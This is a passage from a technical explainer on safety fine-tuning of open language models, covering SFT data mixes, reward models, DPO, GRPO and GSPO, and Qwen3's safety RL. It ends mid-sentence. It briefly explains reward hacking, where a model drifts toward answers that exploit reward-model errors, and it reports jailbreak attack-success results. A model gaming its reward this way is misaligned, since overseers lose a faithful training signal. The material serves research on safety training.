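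NVIDIA still used a method very like context distillation for Nemotron 3 Nano in 2025. It wrapped harmful prompts in safety instructions to obtain suitable refusals, with a special template for self-harm that encouraged the use of helplines. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA replaced the wrappers with the response policy.

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta focused on training the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It collected adversarial prompts, which try to get a harmful answer, and **borderline prompts**, which resemble them but deserve help. One borderline prompt asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. A model that has learned to react to the word "steal" will refuse, so the training data pairs the prompt with a helpful answer to correct this. Meta used a higher ratio of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas, and reported that SFT worked very well when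 the balance between the two kinds was right.

Meta also concluded that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity. Most of the data still came from human annotators, who made mistakes and applied the subtler policies inconsistently, so Meta built AI tools to check their work. It also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals, rewrote old examples to match, and trained a classifier to check the results.

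The right mix depended on the size of the model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to become comparably safe. The larger model was better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones, so it could reach a low violation rate with fewer false refusals. The small open-weight models that people can run on a laptop are therefore the hardest to make both safe and useful. If a developer uses the same dataset for every size, the smallest model will probably balance safety and usefulness worst.

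### Training with and without safety examples

Google's report on Gemma 4 and Alibaba's on Qwen3 disclose too little about their safety examples to show how much these contribute.

To find that out, somebody has to train the same base model twice, with and without them. The Allen Institute did this for Tülu 3, using Llama 3.1 8B, and published the results:

| Test | Full mix | Without safety data |
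|---|---|---|
| Safety average | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 71.0 |

The safety score fell by 18 points, while none of the other eleven scores moved by as much as two. The Allen Institute described its safety data as "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it affected little besides safety. This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse without becoming less capable, at least at this size and on these tests. The Allen Institute also found that pairs of contrasting prompts, similar to Meta's borderline prompts, helped prevent over-refusal.

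The model without safety data still scored 74.7. It must have learned some caution from other parts of the mix, perhaps because OpenAI models wrote many of the general answers and sometimes refused.

A newer experiment uses Qwen3. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, fine-tuned three of its smaller base models on about 10,000 examples each. One mix was half safety and half general, one contained only safety examples, and one contained none. They also varied the author of the reasoning traces, using either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the base model itself. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts and jailbreaks that got a harmful answer, averaged over seven benchmarks:

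| Base model | Before SFT | Author of traces | Half safety | Only safety | No safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | Claude | 17.2% | 8.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | Itself | 17.2% | 18.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | Claude | 22.8% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | Itself | 10.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | Claude | 10.5% | 7.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | Itself | 12.6% | 9.2% | 11.6% |

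In five of the six rows, attacks succeeded more often without the safety examples than with the balanced mix. The exception is a difference of one point, which could easily be noise. So the newer result agrees with Tülu's in direction, although the effect ranges from about 20 points to almost nothing.

Surprisingly, SFT without any safety examples usually still made the models safer. This may be because all the traces followed a scheme that has the model consider the user's intent and the possible consequences of an answer, even for a mathematics problem. A model that has practised this on harmless prompts may do some of it on harmful ones too. Ordinary fine-tuning data would not follow this scheme, so the column without safety examples probably understates how much safety a typical developer would lose by leaving them out.

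The column with only safety examples shows low attack success in four of the six rows, but that measure doesn't include refusals of harmless requests. The experiment's tests of general ability, mostly mathematics and multiple-choice questions, would hardly detect them either. When Zhao and colleagues measured over-refusal in a related experiment on Qwen3-4B, training on harmful prompts alone reduced attack success to zero but sharply increased over-refusal. A mix with 25% harmful prompts gave the best overall balance. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding too many safety examples during further fine-tuning also made models reject harmless queries.

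*Safety Mid-Training* mainly proposes teaching safety earlier, between pre-training and SFT. On Qwen3-4B, using a set of safety and general reasoning traces as SFT data left attack success at 22.8%, no better than standard SFT with Claude's traces. Using the same set for mid-training reduced it to 7.5%. The stage may not be the only cause of this difference, because the mid-training loss includes prompt tokens, which developers normally exclude from the SFT loss. The benefit lasted through SFT without any safety examples, after which models that had received the full version of this mid-training had attack success rates of 5–11%.

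Which model writes the examples also matters, but not consistently. Qwen3-4B did much better with its own traces than with Claude's, while Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with its own on the balanced mix. *Beyond SFT* (2025) describes a similar mismatch. The STAR-1 safety dataset improved a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 more than it improved IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, which the paper attributes to the data resembling what DeepSeek-derived models already write. Developers who use a public safety set such as NVIDIA's therefore can't count on getting NVIDIA's results, and need to test it on their own base model.

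## Training on preferences with reward models and DPO

The SFT loss has no term for a bad answer. Preference training adds such a term, using pairs of a better and a worse answer, such as a short refusal and the fake bank email. RLHF first trains a reward model on these pairs, while DPO trains the language model on them directly.

### Turning choices into scores

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs a score. Meta built its reward models for Llama 2 from checkpoints of the chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model whose knowledge differed from the chat model's might favour made-up answers.

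Annotators don't supply the scores. They only choose the better of two answers, and training has to find scores that fit their choices. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

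Here $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L_{\text{reward}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model gives the refusal and the email the same score, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693. If the refusal scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.127. If the email scores two points higher, the loss is 2.127, and training makes a large correction.

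The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to both would not change it. A score of 3 can therefore mean different things for different prompts. This is a problem for developers who want a fixed cutoff between safe and unsafe answers, as Meta did for Llama 2.

### The KL penalty

RLHF trains the language model to write answers that score well while staying close to its starting point:

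$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers the model writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely write. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

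The penalty is necessary because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those in its training pairs. Suppose annotators slightly preferred refusals that mention the law. The reward model might then give an even higher score to a refusal that cites six statutes, although no annotator judged one. Without the penalty, training would drift towards such answers, a problem known as reward hacking. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty also keeps the answers varied, because the model might otherwise repeat a single high-scoring one.

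The objective has an exact solution:

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write the refusal and the email, and the reward model scores the refusal 0.5 points higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the best model writes the refusal $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as often as the email. With $\beta=0.5$, it writes the refusal only about 2.7 times as often. The email's probability stays above zero in both cases.

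Developers can't compute this formula directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. RLHF instead approaches the solution gradually, adjusting the weights after each batch of scored answers. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits the size of each adjustment. This process takes a lot of compute because the developer has to run several models at once and generate new text throughout training.

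### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the same formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both answers have the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels. Putting what remains into the pairwise loss gives the DPO loss:

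$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Training needs only the probabilities that the model being trained and the reference model assign to existing text. The expression in square brackets is the log-ratio gap. It measures how much more the refusal's log-probability has risen, relative to the reference model, than the email's has.

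At the start the two models are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.693. The table shows two ways for the gap to reach 5, with $\beta=0.1$:

| State of training | Change in log-probability of the refusal | Change in log-probability of the email | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Refusal up, email down | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Both down | −2 | −7 | 5 | 0.474 |

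A gap of 5 means the odds of the refusal over the email have grown 148-fold. The loss has fallen by only a third, because $\beta$ shrinks the gap to 0.5. To bring the loss down to 0.1, the gap would have to reach about 22.5, a six-billion-fold increase in the odds. So DPO keeps widening the gap long after the model has learned to prefer the refusal, and developers need to stop it early.

The push does weaken as the gap grows, because the gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta\times\text{gap})$. This weight falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.38 at a gap of 5. A pair with a gap of −5, which the model still ranks in the wrong order, has a weight of 0.62. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

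The last row of the table shows a well-known weakness. The refusal has become about seven times less likely, but the loss is as low as in the row above because the email's probability has fallen even further. That probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which might be better refusals, gibberish, or a differently worded fake email.

DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, provided that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices correctly and there are enough preference pairs. In practice they learn from different text. If the model finds a new way to write the bank email halfway through RLHF, the reward model can give that version a low score, but DPO with a fixed set of pairs can't correct for it. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, but they tested models of no more than 6 billion parameters,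 which left open whether it would work for much larger ones.

### Llama 2's two reward models

For Llama 2, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, chose one, and recorded how much better it was on a four-point scale. For the safety comparisons, the annotator wrote an adversarial prompt and chose the safer answer.

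Annotators also labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, and Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Only 18% of the remaining safety pairs contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% of the pairs. In the other 35%, both were unsafe, so the preference only showed which was less bad.

Detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asked for them, and also unsafe. A single score has to combine these judgements, so Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table shows how often each agreed with the annotators on test pairs. "Clear pairs" are those in which the annotator had marked one answer as significantly better:

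| Reward model | Safety, clear pairs | Safety, all pairs | Helpfulness, clear pairs | Helpfulness, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.3% | 64.5% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | 89.9% | 62.8% | 80.7% | 63.2% |

The helpfulness model judged safety nearly as well as the safety model did, but the safety model judged helpfulness poorly. This is partly because half of the helpfulness model's training mix came from other sources, including the safety comparisons, while only 10% of the safety model's mix was helpfulness data. Still, separate models seem to have helped mainly by protecting the helpfulness score. The low figures for all pairs are less of a concern because many of the pairs were close to a tie.

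During PPO, Meta combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1, with a switching rule:

$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag, or } R_s<0.15\\[2pt] R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Meta tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe answers, and only the safety score counted for those. A request for a fake bank email would be tagged. For an untagged prompt, such as a request for a cake recipe, the helpfulness score counted unless the answer's safety score was below 0.15.

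On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt therefore had a good chance of being scored for helpfulness alone, so the method relied heavily on prompts being tagged.

The rule also has a drawback on tagged prompts, where helpfulness doesn't count at all. If the question about how to recognise a fake bank email were tagged, a useful explanation would earn no more reward than an equally safe refusal. This may account for some of Llama 2's over-refusal. In an experiment, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raised the number of safety examples in steps from zero to about 100,000. The average safety score rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed flat, although both scores came from Meta's own reward models. The false refusal rate also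 rose. With all the safety data, it was still only about 0.05% on ordinary prompts, but much higher on 210 borderline ones, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

Meta trained five RLHF versions. The first four used only **rejection sampling**, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and Meta fine-tunes the model on the best one. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for this step, and Meta trained the smaller models on the ones selected. For the fifth version, Meta also ran PPO after rejection sampling. Each PPO run took 200 to 400 steps. For the largest model, a step took about five and a half minutes, so a run took roughly 18 to 37 hours.

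Meta collected new comparisons every week to keep the reward model accurate between training runs, because a reward model trained on an old version's answers becomes less accurate as the language model changes. Within a run, the KL penalty limits that change. The third version of the language model, trained only on answers from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, which it says fixed the problem.

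### Llama 3 and Llama 4

For Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with DPO. It had tried PPO as well, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. The whole procedure ran six times, and each round had the same steps:

1. Annotators compare answers from the latest models. They sometimes also edit the better answer to improve it, which gives a ranking of three.
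2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best current model writes 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks one.
4. Meta fine-tunes the pre-trained model on these answers together with synthetic and human-written data.
5. Meta applies DPO with $\beta=0.1$, mostly using the newest comparisons.

The reward model still influences the result because Meta used it to select much of the SFT data. DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, and Meta partly made up for this by using the newest comparisons, whose answers came from models similar to the one being trained. Meta also dropped pairs in which the annotator saw little difference between the answers.

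Meta made two changes to keep DPO stable. It removed formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a turn, from the loss. These tokens appear in both answers, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at once, and Meta saw models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta also added the ordinary SFT loss on the better answer, multiplied by 0.2, to address the problem of both answers becoming less likely. This term rises if the refusal's probability falls, which partly offsets the reduction in loss from making the email even less likely.

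For safety, Meta added adversarial and borderline prompts to the DPO pairs. As with SFT, it adjusted the mix to the model's size.

Meta also found that pairs worked particularly well when the two answers were "nearly orthogonal in an embedding space". An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and orthogonal texts have little in common. A refusal and a complete fake email would probably qualify, but two refusals worded slightly differently would not. Meta doesn't report how much this helped, or how safe the model was before and after DPO, so DPO's contribution to Llama 3's safety is unknown.

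Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a different order, with light SFT followed by online reinforcement learning and then light DPO. "Online" means the model learns from answers it writes during training. Meta found that heavy SFT and DPO could restrict the model's exploration during reinforcement learning and make it less accurate at reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore removed more than half of the SFT data for Llama 4 Maverick, using Llama models to identify easy examples, and 95% of the data for the much larger Behemoth. Meta used DPO for the remaining corner cases in answer quality.

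The same reasoning ought to apply to refusals. If SFT has made a model refuse nearly every question about bank fraud, it will almost never write a helpful answer during reinforcement learning, so there will be little for a reward to reinforce. Meta doesn't discuss this, and mentions only "the right level of safety data at each stage" on safety. It reports that Llama 4 refuses fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, but doesn't attribute the drop to a particular training stage.

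### Qwen2.5, Mixtral and Ministral 3

Alibaba combined DPO and reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5, released in 2024. After SFT on more than a million examples, it ran one pass of DPO over about 150,000 pairs. These covered mathematics, coding, following instructions and logical reasoning, where answers are usually right or wrong but a reward model may fail to distinguish the two. To build the pairs, Alibaba had the SFT model answer new questions, then used answers that passed checks such as running the code as the preferred responses and those that failed as the rejected ones.

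Alibaba addressed safety in the online stage that followed. People and automatic systems labelled answers for harmlessness and bias, as well as truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness and relevance, and Alibaba trained a reward model on these labels. The language model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored well within the group. Training started with the prompts whose answers varied most in score, which makes sense because eight equally good refusals give no basis for favouring one over another.

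Llama 3 learned about refusals partly through DPO, whereas Qwen2.5 used DPO mainly for subjects with right answers and applied its safety preferences through a reward model. You therefore can't tell whether a developer used DPO for safety just from the fact that it used DPO.

Mistral trained the instruction-following version of Mixtral 8x7B, its mixture-of-experts model from December 2023, with SFT and then DPO on pairs of answers. It has not published those pairs, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them contained refusals. Mistral trained Ministral 3 with online DPO, in which the model in training writes new answers and a reward model ranks them. The loss function is still the one from DPO, but the pairs now reflect what the model currently writes. However, the developer again needs a reward model and has to generate text during training, which the original DPO was designed to avoid.

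| Model | Order of post-training | Known role of safety preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO | Separate safety reward model |
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | SFT, DPO | Not disclosed |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO | Adversarial and borderline pairs in DPO |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | SFT, DPO, online reinforcement learning | Harmlessness labels for the reward model |
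| Llama 4 (2025) | Light SFT, online reinforcement learning, light DPO | Some safety data at each stage |
| Ministral 3 (2025) | SFT and online DPO, with reinforcement learning for the reasoning models | Not disclosed |

### Whether developers still use DPO

Most of the newest models from these developers appear not to use DPO. It isn't among the main post-training stages that Alibaba lists for Qwen3, NVIDIA for Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra, or Meta for Muse Glimmer. Gemma 4 follows the approach of Gemma 3, which used reinforcement learning with averaged reward models. These lists can omit small stages, so some of these developers may still use DPO for minor fixes, but it is prominent only in Ministral 3's training.

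Developers have probably moved away from DPO because they now need large-scale online reinforcement learning anyway, for reasoning and for agents. Once they have built that system, adding a safety reward is easier than running a separate stage with its own preference pairs, and there are no fixed pairs to become outdated as the model changes. Some developers still train on preferences with other methods. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, still has a round of RLHF.

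DPO remains popular with people who adapt finished models because it takes little compute and needs no reinforcement learning system. Most public experiments on DPO and safety therefore add more safety training to a model that its developer has already trained for safety.

### SFT and DPO on the same prompts

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) compared SFT with DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini wrote a refusal to each of 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. SFT trained the models to imitate these refusals, while DPO trained them to prefer each refusal to the dataset's most unsafe answer to the same prompt.

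The StrongREJECT score in the table measures how well a model resists two kinds of jailbreak, out of a best possible 100. The WildChat figure is the percentage of toxic prompts from real conversations that the model refuses. IFEval tests how well a model follows exact instructions.

| Model | Test | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 90.5 | 63.6 | 95.5 |
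| Qwen2.5-7B | WildChat | 16.0 | 64.2 | 41.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | StrongREJECT | 56.6 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildChat | 15.8 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 67.3 | 57.1 | 41.2 | 43.3 |

The effects of SFT and DPO differed between Qwen and Llama. On Qwen, SFT made the model much safer than DPO did, but it lowered the instruction-following score by seven points, while DPO lowered it by one. On Llama, DPO matched SFT on StrongREJECT but lowered instruction-following by 26 points, while SFT lowered it by ten.

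The comparison is also not quite fair to DPO. SFT made three passes over the data and DPO only one, so with the same batch size SFT had three times as many updates. The tests also don't measure over-refusal. XSTest, another of the benchmarks, includes harmless prompts that look harmful, but Sun and colleagues used only its harmful ones. Both models were trained only on refusals, so they may well have become more reluctant to answer harmless questions.

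Sun and colleagues then added 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, to protect the models' other abilities. With DPO, this removed almost all of the safety gain on StrongREJECT. Qwen scored 46.9 and Llama 57.3, each within about two points of where it had started. With SFT, they still scored 70.4 and 71.4. In the general pairs, the better answer is usually the more helpful one, so half of the DPO training probably pushed the models towards compliance. This fits with Meta's decision to tune the proportions for each size of Llama 3.

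Their own method worked better. It uses a few hundred general examples to estimate which changes to the weights would affect other abilities, and removes those changes from each safety update. With this method, DPO raised Llama's StrongREJECT score to 85.9 and left IFEval at 63.8, compared with 41.2 after plain DPO. The safety gain was somewhat smaller than with plain DPO, and training takes longer. For SFT, the time rose from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

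### Adding safety with 2,000 pairs

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) studied how little DPO data is enough to make a model resist jailbreaks. They built a dataset called Egida by rewriting 2,949 dangerous requests in 20 styles of jailbreak, for a total of 61,830 prompts. They trained and tested on different topics and different jailbreaks, so a model could not do well just by remembering a particular jailbreak. For example, the training set included cybercrime and violent crime, while the test set included fraud and illegal weapons.

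Four models each had a separate set of preference pairs: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each model first answered the training prompts. Its unsafe answers became the rejected answers in the pairs, and safe answers from two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, became the preferred ones, so every pair targeted a mistake the model had made.

Training on about 2,000 pairs cut the attack success rate by 10% to 30%, and the computing cost about $3 for the 8-billion-parameter model and $20 for the 72-billion-parameter one. After training, even the most effective jailbreak style succeeded only about 5% of the time. The result varied considerably with the model's size and family, which Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues take as a sign that pre-training choices matter.

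Because the test topics and jailbreaks were separate from those used in training, this is fairly convincing evidence that DPO can teach a model more than which specific prompts are bad. The 5% figure is less certain because Llama Guard 3, which classified the answers as safe or unsafe, disagreed with human raters too often to measure such a low rate precisely. In a check on 1,000 requests, it agreed with the raters 78% of the time, slightly more than they agreed with one another (75%).

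DPO can also overfit its training pairs. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the prompt reduced a model's uncertainty as it processed each answer. They split 20,000 pairs into two halves, one where the reduction was similar for both answers and one where it was very different. Models trained on the uneven half separated preferred answers from rejected ones more strongly during training but did worse on safety tests afterwards. A Mistral model trained on that half did 1.3 points worse on StrongREJECT and four points worse on XSTest than one trained on the even half.

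The differences are small, but their direction matters because DPO tries to increase the separation. A developer who watches only the training numbers could choose the less safe model. The result somewhat conflicts with Meta's preference for very dissimilar answers in Llama 3. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suspect that the sharp contrast between a refusal and a harmful answer makes the problem worse. Meta gives no figures, so it is hard to say which advice is better, and the answer may depend on whether the other pairs include enough borderline prompts.

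## Reinforcement learning with safety rewards

PPO, the algorithm used to train the last version of Llama 2, needs a value model, an extra network that predicts how well an answer will score. Training reinforces answers that score higher than predicted, so it works less well when the predictions are poor. The value model is also usually about as large as the language model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, doesn't use a value model. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the group average. Alibaba and NVIDIA both use GRPO or a closely related algorithm.

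### Scoring answers against their group

For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the **advantage** of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage means the answer scored above its group's average.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to the request for a fake bank email. Three refuse and score 1, and five provide the email and score 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each refusal has an advantage of +1.29 and each email −0.77. A good answer has a larger advantage when it is rarer, so if only one of the eight had been a refusal, its advantage would have been +2.65.

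If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that such a group has no effect on the weights, apart from any KL penalty. A model that always refuses the bank request, or always writes the email, learns nothing more from it. Safety training with GRPO therefore depends on prompts where the model is inconsistent. SFT has to come first so that there are some refusals to reinforce, and the developer has to find harder prompts as the model improves.

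Answers are compared only within their group, so if all eight are harmful and their scores vary a little, the least harmful one gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely. According to *OR Else* (2026), the advantage estimate also depends on group size, the variety of the rewards and the formula for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that formula would lower the refusals' advantage from 1.29 to 1.21.

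According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO keeps two copies of the model in memory (the one in training and the frozen reference), while PPO keeps three. But developers usually generate far more answers per prompt with GRPO, because it calculates each answer's advantage solely by comparing it with the other answers to the same prompt.

The advantages then enter this objective, which training maximises:

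$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}m_{i,t}\Big],\qquad m_{i,t}=\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in answer $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. These two models differ because developers often make several updates from one batch of answers. Once the probability of a good answer's token has risen by a set margin, the clip function removes the incentive to raise it further in that batch. It also removes the incentive to keep lowering the probability of a bad answer's token once it has fallen by a set margin. The standard version also subtracts a KL penalty like the one in RLHF.

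Two features of this formula matter for refusals. First, all tokens in an answer share one advantage. If a model reasons for 5,000 tokens and then refuses in 40, training reinforces the reasoning along with the refusal, even if the reasoning contains a draft of the email. Second, the formula divides by the answer's length, so each token of a long bad answer is penalised less than each token of a short one. *OR Else* mentions Dr. GRPO, a version that corrects a bias that can favour longer answers.

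### GSPO

Alibaba found GRPO unstable on its large models. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) attributes this to the token ratios $w_{i,t}$. Each ratio is based on a single sampled token, so it is noisy, and the noise accumulates over long answers. Mixture-of-experts models make this worse because an update can change which experts process a token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the experts activated for the same answer changed after each update. Training sometimes collapsed, and returning to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the settings did not fix it.

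Their alternative, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), keeps the group advantage but uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/n_i}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose the probability of one token in a 2,000-token answer rises from 10% to 15%, and the others don't change. That token's ratio is 1.5, above the upper limit of 1.27 in the GRPO runs, so GRPO would ignore the token if the answer was good. The ratio for the whole answer is about 1.0002, within GSPO's limit of 1.0004, so GSPO would use every token and weight them all equally.

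GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO in these runs because it drops whole answers, but the model still learned faster with the same compute. Zheng and colleagues credit GSPO with part of the improvement in the Qwen3 models of mid-2025. It is less clear why GSPO works better. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with GSPO-style clipping, once with the ratio as a weight and once without. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from clipping whole answers and not from the reweighting.

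These experiments all cover mathematics and code. In safety training, the choice between GRPO and GSPO mostly affects whether a run is stable, and the reward determines what the model learns.

### The four stages of Qwen3

In its report on Qwen3, the Qwen Team describes four post-training stages for the largest models:

1. **Cold start.** SFT on reasoning traces teaches the model to work through problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. The team kept this stage short to leave room for improvement later.
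2. **Reasoning RL.** The model practises with GRPO on 3,995 problems, each with an automatic check. In 170 steps, the largest model's score on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.
3. **Thinking mode fusion.** Another round of SFT teaches the model to answer either with a reasoning trace ("thinking" mode) or without one.
4. **General RL.** The model trains on more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria.

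The first two stages can include almost no training on refusals. For the cold start, the team removed queries whose answers were hard to verify, including requests for general text. That filter would remove a request for a fake bank email. The second stage needs an automatic check for the answer to every prompt, and there is no such check for refusals.

The third stage could include safety training. Its examples without reasoning cover coding, mathematics, following instructions, multilingual tasks, creative writing, question answering and role-playing. Refusals would fit into several of these categories, although the team doesn't mention any. The examples with reasoning reuse the problems from the first stage, so nearly all are mathematics, code and science. If the third stage did include refusals, the model probably saw them mainly without reasoning.

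The fourth stage offers the best opportunity. It uses three types of reward:

- Rules, such as a check that the answer has the requested format. For safety, a rule could do little more than look for stock phrases.
- A comparison with a reference answer, which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct carries out. The reference for the bank request could be a well-written refusal.
- A reward model trained on human preferences, for prompts without a reference answer. This is the most likely route, because Alibaba had put harmlessness labels into the reward model for Qwen2.5.

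However, the Qwen Team describes the third type as a way to improve engagement and helpfulness. The team sorts the tasks into five groups: following instructions, following formats, matching preferences, using tools, and specialised settings such as answering from retrieved documents. Safety isn't one of the groups. It may still be among the 20 or so tasks, but nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much of the training it took up.

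Alibaba trained six of the smaller models, including Qwen3-4B, by distillation from the larger ones instead of putting them through the four stages. Distillation took about a tenth as much compute.

### Qwen3-4B-SafeRL

In September 2025, Alibaba published an experiment with a dedicated safety reward. It gave the finished Qwen3-4B a further round of reinforcement learning, using its guard model Qwen3Guard to score the answers. The resulting model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, has its own repository on Hugging Face, and the standard Qwen3-4B does not include this training.

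The Qwen Team tried two rewards. The safety-only reward depends on the guard model alone. For a prompt $x$, a reasoning trace $t$ and an answer $y$,

$$r_{\text{safety}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the guard model rates both } t \text{ and } y \text{ as safe}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A "Controversial" rating counts as not safe. Scoring the trace as well covers cases where a model drafts the email in its reasoning and then declines to send it.

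The hybrid reward adds $h(x,y)$, a helpfulness score from a reward model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

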